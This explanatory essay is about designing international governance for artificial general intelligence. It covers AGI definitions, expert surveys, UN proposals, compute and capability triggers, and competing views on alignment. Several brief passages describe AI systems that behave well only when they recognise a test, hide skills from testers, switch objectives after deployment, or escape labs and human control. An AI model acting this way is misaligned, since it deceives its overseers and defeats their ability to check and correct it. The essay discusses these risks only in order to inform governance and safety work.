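# Governing the Emergence of Artificial General Intelligence: The Design Questions a Global Model Must Answer

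## Where the questions come from and what they ask

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks and can act on its own on new problems. Narrow AI does one job or a few, such as reading scans or steering a car. Whether AGI already exists depends partly on the definition. UNCPGA (2025), a report by nine experts for a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly, defines AGI as any system that equals or outdoes human performance at most cognitive tasks. The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), a study by a think tank in Washington, also requires the system to be able to edit its own code. An AI that does most office work as well as an office worker but cannot rewrite its own code would therefore meet only the first definition.

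Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. The Millennium Project again adds a condition, reserving the term for AGI that has become independent of humans and pursues purposes that people neither understand nor control. By this definition, "a superintelligence under human control" is a contradiction in terms, which is a problem for anyone who wants to write rules for one.

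An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its legitimate overseers intend, including when nobody is watching and in situations its training did not cover. A system is not aligned if it deletes names from a hospital's waiting list when told to shorten the list, or if it behaves well in tests because it recognises them as tests.

A governance model is a full set of answers about an agreement: which systems it covers, what proof of safety it requires, who belongs, which institution runs it, how members check on each other, what happens to violators, and how the rules change. Most proposals cover only some of these questions. Someone who calls for "an IAEA for AI", modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has named an institution but left most of the other questions open.

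### Why one country's rules may not be enough

A government can regulate the developers on its own soil. But an AGI released by one developer could affect everyone, in areas from financial markets to military deterrence, as The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* points out. A trained model is also a file that people can copy across a border in hours, and the chips that run it are traded internationally.

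Competition makes this worse. Suppose one country requires six months of safety tests before each release and its neighbour requires none. If a four-month lead is enough to win the customers, the developer that had to test loses the market, and the tests make nobody safer because the untested system is on sale everywhere.

A treaty among all states is not necessarily the answer. Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI company SingularityNET, told the Millennium Project that governments would sign such treaties and then not obey them. A participant in the project's later survey thought that trade blocs and military alliances had far more leverage over research than single states did. A treaty could also come too late. The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023) allows about ten years to negotiate an agreement, design the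 system and begin to run it. A start in 2023 would then have produced working rules around 2033, while the nine experts of 2025 thought AGI might well arrive before 2030. If both estimates are right, a quicker arrangement is needed until the full agreement is ready.

### The Millennium Project's study

The project works through more than 70 local groups, called nodes. For Phase 1 of its AGI study, its steering committee reviewed articles, conference proceedings and online sources, and wrote 22 questions under four headings: how AGI might emerge, values, governance, and control. It then presented the views of 55 experts and "thought leaders" from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the EU and Russia, who could choose which questions to answer.

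The Millennium Project interviewed some of the 55 experts, got written replies from others, and took the remaining answers from public statements. Its list marks Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as "via YouTube and OpenAI Blog", so his answers are remarks he made to other audiences, and he may never have read the questions they appear under. Six of the 55 are anonymous, and ChatGPT's answers appear among the human ones in the same format. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group on AI risk, paid for the phase together with the Dubai Future Foundation, and two of the 55, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, are listed with the institute's name. These limitations matter little if the aim is to raise the issues, which is how the project describes Phase 1, but they would seriously weaken any claim about what "55 experts believe".

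In its questions, the committee took for granted that nations and companies are in an "arms race" and that audits of AGI would have to be continuous. Question 15 is about enforcing a UN convention in one version and any international treaty in another. The questions don't address whether anyone should build AGI at all or which systems an agreement should cover, and a drafter needs answers to both.

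For Phase 2 the project ran a Real-Time Delphi, a single online questionnaire that participants can revisit as often as they like to read other people's comments and revise their own answers. The older Delphi method sends experts a series of questionnaires, each built on the results of the last. The project's questionnaire was open from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 of them answered at least one question. They rated possible rules and five models for a global institution, but no model won the support of much more than half of them. Their clearest preference was for an off switch, with 70% giving 9 or 10 out of 10 to a human and automatic ability to turn an AGI off when it breaks its operating rules.

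Such numbers can't bear much weight. The project recruited through its own nodes and contacts, and people who accept an invitation to a survey on governing AGI probably think that AGI needs governing. Glenn, who heads the project, and three other members of its AGI team are on the list of participants. Of those who stated their gender, 76% were men. Europe supplied 39% of the participants and Africa 3%, though nearly a fifth of humanity lives in Africa. The respondents gave 2,109 answers, about nine each. The counts are also inconsistent. 338 minus 229 leaves 109 people who answered nothing, but the report gives 113, and the publisher of the later book mentions 47 countries where the report gives 65.

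A larger gap is that the organisers asked about licences and rules only for *nonmilitary* AGI. One participant objected that AGI would probably come first from unregulated military research, in which case even a highly rated licensing scheme would miss the system that mattered most.

The views are also old. In Phase 1, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the generative AI of the day "a far cry from AGI", and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell thought the missing ideas would take at least a decade to emerge and perhaps another to work at the scale of AGI. In May 2026, Glenn (2026) wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence* that some people think AGI is already here, on the looser definition. The 2023 experts' views on timing are now mostly of historical interest. Their arguments about rivalry, power and enforcement have held up better because these depend on how states and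 companies behave.

Phase 3 consists of five scenarios that run to 2035 and range from failure to success. The project lists them as still in peer review. De Gruyter published the material from the first two phases in August 2025 as a book, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2025).

### The 2025 report to the UN's former Assembly presidents

The Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly, made up of the Assembly's former presidents, decided in Seoul in 2024 to have a panel on AGI and, because of the study, asked Glenn to form and chair it. The other eight members included Russell, Tallinn, the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue, all serving in a personal capacity.

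The Council has standing but no power over governments. A record fourteen former presidents came to its meeting in Bratislava in April 2025. The declaration, which the Slovak diplomat Galbavy (2025) sent to the UN in *Letter dated 22 April 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i*, shows that the Council was still hoping for observer status at the Assembly. The panel's report, which came out that May, was advice from a group of experts to a group of retired officials, and no member state had agreed to anything. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* nevertheless described it as a warning from the United Nations.

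David Wood, a futurist on the Millennium Project's AGI team, reproduced much of the English text on his blog, dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*. The panel feared six outcomes if governments did nothing:

- irreversible consequences, because people who lose control of AGI may have no way to regain it
- weapons of mass destruction in the hands of more states and of terrorists
- cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals and other critical systems
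- concentration of power, with mass unemployment, weaker democracies and possibly war
- existential risk, from misuse or from systems that act against human interests
- the loss of the great benefits that well-managed AGI could bring

These fears do not all require the same agreement. Strict control over who may use an AGI would help against a terrorist but not against a system that evades its own developer. The last item concerns what people would lose by going without AGI, so it is a reason against the long halt that the first and fifth might justify.

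The panel wanted the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and consider four proposals. A global observatory would track research and warn governments early. An international system would certify AGI as secure and trustworthy. A framework convention, meaning a treaty that fixes aims and leaves details to later protocols, would set tiers of risk and "red lines". The UN would also study whether it needs an AGI agency. But in the same report, the panel wrote that leading developers had "no viable proposal so far" for preventing the gravest risks with high confidence. Inspectors cannot honestly certify AGI as secure and trustworthy until developers know how to make it so, which requires solving alignment.

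The Council submitted the report to the President of the General Assembly, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), and by November 2025 there had been briefings at UN side events and a dinner with the President. In March 2026, *A Necessary Precaution* (Fucsko, 2026) assessed an open letter, issued through the Club of Rome, that still called for the special session. Two months later, Glenn listed the session for the Council under "For Discussion", as something member states might request.

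Meanwhile the UN had set up a different body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. It is the closest match to the observatory, although its mandate comes from an earlier UN agreement, the Global Digital Compact. In a message that Glenn quoted in May 2026, Bengio regretted that the panel had no working group on AGI and that many members were more concerned with present harms. He expected the panel to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow.

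By September this had changed. Just before the Assembly's general debate, the scientific panel issued a brief on that subject, warning of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight (ITWeb, *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate*). President Trump replied within the hour that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, a reply also quoted in Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The fears in the 2025 report are now a prominent topic at the Assembly, but the report's central request has made no progress, and the country with the most at stake in any such agreement has publicly refused the idea.

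### From 22 questions to eight decisions

The Millennium Project grouped its questions by theme. The table regroups them by the decision they help to settle, which is what someone drafting an agreement needs. Question 6 appears twice because it has two halves. A few placements are debatable. For example, rights for AGIs could also go with alignment.

| Decision | Questions from the 2023 list, shortened |
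|---|---|
| Which AI systems the rules cover | 1. How might today's AI develop into AGI? 2. What are the worst outcomes without good governance? |
| Whether alignment can be achieved, and what would prove it | 3. What initial conditions would keep a harmful superintelligence from emerging? 6a. How can developers achieve alignment? 19. How can governance correct harmful actions that designers did not foresee? |
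| What to do if nobody can show alignment | 6b. If alignment is impossible, what is the best way to manage the situation? 9. What risks come from attempts to govern AGI? |
| How to bring in rival states and companies | 7. How can rivals cooperate during an "arms race"? 21. How can an agreement keep the race from escalating into war? |
| Which institution to choose | 8. What models of global governance are there? 14. Who does the most useful work on the subject? |
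| How to check compliance and act on violations | 15. What enforcement powers does a treaty need? 16. How can governments keep AGI from criminals and terrorists? 17. How would continuous audits deal with values? 18. What could disrupt enforcement? |
| How to prevent the concentration of power, and whose values count | 4. What further values does AGI call for? 5. Which values come first? 10. Should AGIs have rights? 13. How can a treaty keep power from centralising? |
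| How to test the agreement and keep it up to date | 11. How can governance adapt to new issues? 12. What trials could inform the treaty text? 20. How will quantum computing affect control? 22. What else needs an answer? |

The order matters mostly because of alignment. If developers can align AGI and prove it, the agreement is a licensing system in which inspectors examine the proof and members argue about access and profits. If nobody can prove it yet, the agreement has to hold development back until someone can. If alignment turns out to be impossible, the agreement's purpose is to prevent AGI from existing at all. In the Millennium Project's first report, an anonymous retired OECD expert considered that last possibility and imagined a moratorium of 10 to 20 years, starting with a ban on large data centres and extending over time to smaller and smaller computers.

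The more likely a secretly built system is to cause a catastrophe, the fewer attempts inspectors can afford to miss. Suppose that violators make ten secret attempts to build a prohibited system over the life of an agreement, and that every attempt inspectors miss succeeds. The expected number of catastrophes is the number of attempts, times the share that inspectors miss, times the chance that a system built in secret causes a catastrophe. If alignment is well understood and that chance is 1%, inspectors who miss half of the attempts leave an expected 10 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.05 catastrophes. If alignment is unsolved and the chance is 50%, inspectors can miss only 1% of the attempts for the expected number to stay at 10 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05. The figures are invented, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them. Pessimism about alignment pushes the drafter towards near-perfect detection,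 membership of every state that could build AGI, and penalties strong enough to stop a project already under way.

Answers to later questions can also change the answers to earlier ones. If inspectors cannot reach 99% by any method that states would accept, a ban may give less protection than it does on paper, and the drafter has to go back and consider whether a weaker rule with better compliance would leave the world safer. A drafter should therefore expect to go through the list more than once. The first pass still has to start with coverage, since nobody can test, license or halt a system under the agreement until the parties have agreed which systems it covers.

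## Deciding which AI systems the rules cover

An agreement cannot simply apply its rules to "AGI." A legal duty needs a trigger, meaning a measurable fact that determines when a developer's duty begins. If the duty is meant to prevent harm, that fact must also be measurable before the harm occurs. Experts disagree about which systems qualify as AGI, and under some definitions a system qualifies only when it may already be hard to stop.

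OpenAI and Microsoft used the term in a contract anyway. The contract gave Microsoft certain rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI reached AGI, which gave OpenAI a motive to declare AGI early. Revised terms required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration, according to programmer Simon Willison's history of the clause. In February 2026 both companies confirmed that the definition and the process still stood. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement, promising more predictability. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, a fixed period has replaced the AGI trigger. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the age of AGI. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the word was now more of a spiritual concept and no longer had anything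 to do with the Microsoft deal.

Two companies with good lawyers and a single contract abandoned the term "AGI". It would be harder to use in a treaty, because developers would have a motive to deny that they had built AGI to avoid the duties that followed. Inspectors also couldn't use a fixed date to determine which machines to examine.

### What each definition would cover

Glenn's May 2026 slides for the Council of former Assembly presidents divide AGI into three stages. "Early AGI" equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks. "Mid AGI" can rewrite its own code and improve itself, which Glenn thought developers could achieve in two to five years. "Later AGI" is the transition to a superintelligence beyond human control. The Millennium Project's definition includes a condition about editing code, so it describes something close to the middle stage. But Glenn warns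 that, without regulation, people might be unable to turn off a system at that stage. A treaty that covered only systems meeting the project's definition might therefore apply too late for anyone to enforce it.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a definition that is easier to measure, describing AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts tests that psychologists use on people to measure ten abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, vision and memory. Each ability counts for 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things.

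This test is useful for measuring progress, but it would make an odd legal trigger. Rhythm and musical judgment are worth one point each, so a system that could design a pathogen but had no sense of rhythm would not reach 100%. The total can also overstate a system's abilities, since a system with no lasting memory could score 90%. People grade many of the tasks by hand, and two graders may honestly reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of AGI definitions, points out that the test omits autonomous agency and does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. Google DeepMind has since published its own list of ten faculties, including attention and social cognition (Fortune, 2026).

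Hendrycks and colleagues did not intend their score to measure danger. They define "pandemic AI" and "cyberwarfare AI" separately and note that such systems can arrive before AGI.

GPT-6 Astra shows how far definitions of AGI diverge. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, counts the model as AGI under criteria the firm wrote in 2025. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares the model's results with the definition in OpenAI's Charter. The table adds the other definitions. Some of the verdicts are inferences from published results.

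| Definition | What it requires | Does GPT-6 Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| "Early AGI" (Glenn) | Human level or better in diverse cognitive tasks | Arguably yes |
| "Competent AGI" (Forrester) | Related tasks over several days, in one domain and under close supervision | Yes, though barely, in Forrester's own judgment |
| The Millennium Project | Learns, edits its own code, acts autonomously on new problems | Unclear: it wrote new software tools during a test, which is different from rewriting itself |
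| OpenAI's Charter | Highly autonomous, and better than humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown: it scored 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten abilities | No, if it still has no lasting memory: Forrester notes that what it learns in a run is lost afterwards |

Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the Hendrycks definition, thinks Astra falls below the conventional definitions of AGI. The consultancy Forrester complains that critics like him keep moving the definition towards superintelligence. Marcus and Forrester could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. That disagreement is harmless between them, but under a treaty the answer would determine whether inspectors may enter a building.

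Even if a treaty relies on a single test, it has to specify the setup in which the model takes it. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, in a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which removes that reasoning after every move. A treaty with a 90% threshold would therefore cover Astra only if it used the first setup. The cautious choice is the strongest setup that the developer, or someone who stole the model, could reasonably build.

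### Whether AGI needs rules of its own

In the Millennium Project's survey, 49% of respondents gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to a clear distinction between the governance of AGI and that of narrow AI, which the organisers took to include generative AI. Most of the objections appear under a related question about a UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI. Only 41% thought this would be highly or very highly effective, the lowest figure for any of the five proposed models. Participants expected the definitions to keep changing and the two divisions to argue over their responsibilities. One thought the distinction would be irrelevant once AGI emerged.

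The example of Astra supports the objectors. The question put "frontier models", the most advanced of their day, in the narrow division, so Astra would stay there until someone declared it AGI. The outcome of the argument over that label would determine which officials inspected it. The 49% still have a point, because The Millennium Project's proposed continuous audits would be wasted on software that only reads X-rays. But a drafter can avoid both labels and still give different systems different duties by tying each duty to something measurable.

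### Six possible triggers

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is the best-known trigger for applying the rules, but there are at least five others.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Who can measure it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large new models, whatever their purpose | Small, efficient models and gains made after training | The developer, before training starts |
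| Total chips held | The capacity to train or run large systems | Chips that a developer rents or spreads over many sites | Chip makers, cloud companies and customs officers, before training |
| Tested capability | Dangerous skills, however cheaply a developer produced them | Skills that testers fail to bring out or that the system hides | The developer or outside testers, during and after training |
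| Degree of autonomy | Systems that act for long periods without approval | Systems that only give advice, even to a terrorist | Testers before release, and operators from their logs |
| Automation of AI research | Development that is speeding up inside a company | Dangerous systems that do no research | Mostly the developer, from internal records, before release |
| Type of use | Risks in places such as hospitals and power stations | Stolen systems and those that a developer keeps in-house | Users and sector regulators, usually once use begins |

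Chips are the easiest of these to count early, because somebody has to make and sell them. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 units of his company's hardware, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. It is much harder to see from outside how the owner uses the chips, because the same machines can train a new model or answer millions of customers' questions.

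Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, and companies already use them. OpenAI restricted Astra's most dangerous functions because the model had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, regardless of whether it was AGI. But test scores have margins of error. On a capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, with a range of 159.0 to 164.9, and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a range of 159.3 to 165.8. A threshold of 162 would cover only Fable 5, although the difference between the two scores is too small to be reliable. Developers can also train a model on material similar to the test. Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to rephrase the questions, so the exact test has to stay secret even if the threshold is public.

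A trigger based on autonomy has to state how reliable the system must be. Huxiu reports that the length of task a leading model can do alone falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. A rule for systems that "can work alone for a full day" could therefore include or exclude the same model, depending on the success rate required. Combining too many conditions can also exempt a system that meets all but one. Glenn's slides cite the head of Microsoft AI, who would shut a system down only once it can do all four of these things without human involvement: improve itself by rewriting its code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously.

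Automation of AI research should have its own trigger because it could shorten the time available for every other check. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "recursive AI" for a system that runs the whole research cycle by itself and produces markedly more advanced successors. It would be late to start regulating at that point, so regulators would want to act earlier, perhaps when AI does a third of the work. But that share could be measured in code, researchers' hours or useful ideas, each of which gives a different threshold, and the company developing the AI holds the records for all three.

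Some survey participants wanted to regulate only applications. A model that drafts letters does need fewer checks than the same model running a power grid. But regulating only applications works badly for the gravest risks, because a system could escape from a laboratory before it is approved for any use.

### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act does not use the term AGI. It sets extra duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act's definition of that risk, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, depends on a model's capabilities, its reach and its effects on health, safety, rights or society. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

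The threshold creates only a presumption, so a provider whose model exceeds it may argue that the model's actual capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros and noted that only a handful of companies were developing models of this class.

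The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will, according to the text that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces. A company with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second in total and reach 10^25 in about 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. If it only had to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that total, it might finish training before the Commission heard of the model.

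The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and must do so when necessary for the threshold "to reflect the state of the art". That aim is ambiguous, because the threshold should rise as companies train bigger models if its purpose is to single out the most advanced ones, but fall as developers achieve the same capabilities with less compute if its purpose is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger. The Commission has already raised a different threshold. Its working paper suggested 10^22 FLOP as the sign that a model is general-purpose at all, and the final guidelines of July 2025 use 10^23, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows. Drafters who are more concerned about catastrophe than about paperwork should write the fixed level of danger into the text.

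### How a compute threshold wears out

If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years developers can match a model that once took 10^25 FLOP with only 10^25 ÷ *g*^*t*. After two years, that is 10^25 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, if efficiency triples each year, and 10^25 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, if it grows sixfold. If the original run cost €50 million, the equivalent would cost about €5.6 million in the slower case and €1.4 million in the faster one, even if chips became no cheaper. Many more organisations can afford that, and their training runs would all fall below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

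Nobody knows the rate precisely. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That means efficiency improved roughly 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. A rate of 3 is therefore close to their central estimate, and 6 is a little above their range. Their data end in 2023 and measure how well models predict text, so the data provide little evidence about later training methods or dangerous skills.

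A threshold that falls on a fixed schedule would therefore also become inaccurate. Suppose the parties lower it threefold each year. If the true rate is sixfold, then after two years the threshold is four times too high, and dangerous models fall below it. If the true rate is 1.8-fold, the threshold is nearly three times too low, and inspectors spend their time on weaker models than the parties meant to cover.

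A training-compute threshold can also miss systems that improve after training by using more computation on each answer, either by reasoning for longer or by making repeated attempts. Suppose a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP solves a type of problem on 5% of its attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. The training compute hasn't changed, so the model stays below the threshold. To catch this improvement, an agreement needs to require either testing models with ample computation or counting the chips available to run them.

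Developers can also get around the threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP might pass on much of its skill to one trained with 10^24. The EU guidelines partly address this by counting smaller variants as general-purpose if the larger model they came from was, according to Technology's Legal Edge. A treaty could go further and add the large model's compute to the small one's, which would make 3.1 × 10^25 in this example. This rule is workable when one company makes both models, but much less so when a rival collects the answers through ordinary paid access, because inspectors would have to prove where the training data came from.

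### Military systems

The Millennium Project's survey left out military AGI, but one of the design concepts it offered was the ability to deter AGI arms races. One participant called this a contradiction, though 66% of respondents gave the concept top ratings. Another participant asked how a civilian agency could control the spread of AGI among military agencies, and a third wanted a parallel programme under the UN Security Council.

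The EU's Act likewise does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The practical argument for such an exemption is that the major military powers would probably refuse to join an agreement that opened their defence laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the agreement would achieve little without them. But civilian and military AI are hard to separate. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that the revised partnership lets OpenAI serve American national security customers on any cloud platform. The same company can sell to both markets, and a government could reclassify a civilian training run as military by signing a contract.

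It is easy to underestimate how much risk a full exemption adds. In the earlier example of ten secret attempts with alignment unsolved, inspectors had to miss no more than 1% of attempts. If one attempt in ten takes place at an exempt site, they miss at least 10% even if they catch every attempt elsewhere, and the expected number of catastrophes rises from 0.05 to at least 0.5.

A narrower exemption would cover military use but not training. Every state would register every training run above the threshold, whoever paid for it, but could keep the purpose secret. Military powers may reject even this, since the size of a run reveals something about their plans. But they would have to disclose much less than under full inspection, and the register would at least show whether large runs were moving to military sites once the civilian rules took effect.

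### Signs of failure, and why one trigger is not enough

Regulators should be able to tell from their records that a threshold is outdated before an accident happens. Developers may report a suspicious number of training runs just below the threshold. Models below it may begin to match the test results of models above it, or officials may have to designate more models by hand than the threshold catches automatically. If the threshold instead covers too much, dozens of companies may contest their classification and win because it now includes ordinary products. Inspectors can notice most of these signs only if they also collect some data on models the rules do not cover.

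Combining triggers helps because they miss systems for different reasons. Suppose a compute threshold catches 70% of dangerous systems and capability tests catch 60%. If the misses are independent and either trigger is enough to impose duties, only 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% escape. If the agreement requires both triggers, it catches just 42%. The 12% is a best case, since a secret laboratory would both hide its compute and avoid the tests. Adding triggers also covers more harmless systems, so the broadest trigger should impose only light duties.

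This suggests using a sequence of triggers and mentioning "AGI" only in the preamble. Planned compute or a large stock of chips would oblige a developer to register and accept tests. These duties are a small burden and apply before training. Results on dangerous skills, autonomy or AI research would trigger heavier duties, including a halt, and officials could designate a system that fell below the thresholds. When the triggers conflict, the safer default is the European one, in which a model above the threshold stays covered until its developer shows that it should not be.

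## Deciding whether alignment can be achieved and what would prove it

Once the parties have agreed which systems to cover, they have to decide what a developer must show before running one. That depends on whether anyone can align such a system. In Question 6 of its 2023 study, the Millennium Project asked how developers could achieve alignment and, if that was impossible, how best to manage the situation. The 18 people whose answers appear under the question disagree as much about what the problem is as about whether anyone can solve it.

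### The answers from 2023

Sam Altman favoured trial and error, arguing that developers should learn from faults early and limit the number of situations in which they get only one try. He begins his entry by saying that keeping AI aligned is "almost impossible" once it becomes superintelligent, but he then asks people to treat this as "potentially real", so he was probably conceding a possibility rather than making a forecast. Trial and error works on faults that people can see and survive, such as a chatbot insulting its users, but works badly on a system that behaves well until it has enough access to do serious damage, because the developer then discovers the fault too late.

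Ray Kurzweil, then at Google, expected AI to do much of the alignment work. One method he listed is debate, in which AIs point out flaws in each other's ideas so that a person can judge questions too complex to assess alone. Another is iterated amplification, in which people use a weak AI to help build a stronger aligned one, use that one to help build the next, and so on. If one round fails, every later round is compromised. If each round has a 98% chance of turning an aligned helper into an aligned successor, the chance that 20 rounds all succeed is 0.98^20, or about 67%. Developers would need a way to detect a failed round without relying on the AI it produced.

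Stuart Russell thought perfect alignment infeasible and unnecessary. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want. He argued that such a machine would ask permission before doing anything that might cause harm and would always let people switch it off.

Suppose a machine that runs a dam must decide whether to open a gate. It estimates an 80% chance that opening the gate is worth 10 to the people downstream and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the machine asks first and the operators always answer correctly, they allow only the good openings, and the expected value rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8. But if the operators give the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth 8 × (1 − *e*) − 4*e*, which drops below 4 once *e* exceeds one third. A machine that maximised expected value would then act without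 asking. It would also gain nothing by asking if it were certain what people wanted, so Russell's argument depends on the machine always remaining somewhat uncertain.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared alignment to corporate law, arguing that people already set objectives for superhuman entities, namely companies, and that a machine built to optimise an objective will satisfy it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that companies are made up of people, whereas a superhuman AI would care less about human beings, act much faster than any regulator and coordinate with other AIs better than companies have ever conspired with each other.

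LeCun's argument also depends on training producing a system that optimises the chosen objective. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) call this inner alignment. Outer alignment means stating the right objective. They note that a large enough model could, in theory, follow the intended objective throughout training and switch to another once people start using it. Russell's machines have the same problem, because someone has to train them to be uncertain and check that the training worked.

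Connor Leahy, who ran the alignment company Conjecture, considered full alignment extremely hard and aimed for "boundedness", which means knowing before he runs a system what it can't or won't do. Boundedness is easier to write into a treaty than alignment, because inspectors can check a list of limits without settling what the system is "trying" to do. But firm limits make a system less useful, so its developer has a constant motive to relax them.

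Ben Goertzel thought that researchers had already solved alignment in theory, because a language model can nearly always describe what an ethical person would do. But a system that can describe good behaviour may still behave differently, so this ability falls short of alignment as defined here. Goertzel worried instead that human institutions were misaligned with the good of humanity. The essay *Alignment is not enough* raises a similar concern by imagining a company that has an aligned AGI and a certificate to prove it. The company still should not control the AGI alone, since its shareholders have no mandate from anybody else. Proof that a system is aligned does not settle whose values it should follow.

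Yudkowsky said he had worked on alignment for ten years and given up. He said that nobody knows how to achieve it and that "we should stop". The anonymous retired OECD expert was slightly less definite, saying that current methods were unreliable and that it might be impossible for a lesser intelligence to control a vastly superior one.

Each answer, if it is right, implies a different demand on the developer. The demands in the table are inferences from the answers.

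| Answer | What inspectors should ask for |
|---|---|
| Trial and error (Altman) | A record of faults in weaker versions, and reasons to expect that faults in the next version will be as easy to see |
| Help from AI (Kurzweil) | A check on every AI helper that does not depend on the helper |
| Machines uncertain about human preferences (Russell) | Evidence that the system accepts a shutdown order even when it predicts that the order is a mistake |
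| Objectives set as law sets them for companies (LeCun) | Evidence that the system follows its objective outside the situations it met in training |
| Boundedness (Leahy) | A list of things the system cannot do, with the reason in each case |
| Reform of institutions (Goertzel) | Limits on the owner as well as on the system |
| Stop (Yudkowsky) | Evidence that nobody is building one |

The more hopeful answers have not yet produced an accepted method. Russell sat on the 2025 panel that found that no leading developer had a viable proposal for preventing the gravest risks with high confidence. He also sits on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It states that established evaluation methods cannot give high-confidence assurance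 about the worst a model might do. Both statements are compatible with his view that uncertain machines would be safe, but nobody has shown how to verify that a frontier model is such a machine.

### Whether mathematics rules out alignment

Several computer scientists have claimed that the question has a mathematical answer. The best-known version comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, who argue that no test can reliably tell whether a superintelligence will harm people. They rely on Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Their argument has five steps:

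1. Suppose there is a perfect checker. It takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running the program on that input will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T stops. If T runs forever, the program never reaches the harmful part.
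4. Give the new program to the checker. The answer "harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that it never does.
5. The checker can therefore decide whether any program stops. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. To classify the new program correctly, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742. A perfect checker would have to solve every problem of this kind.

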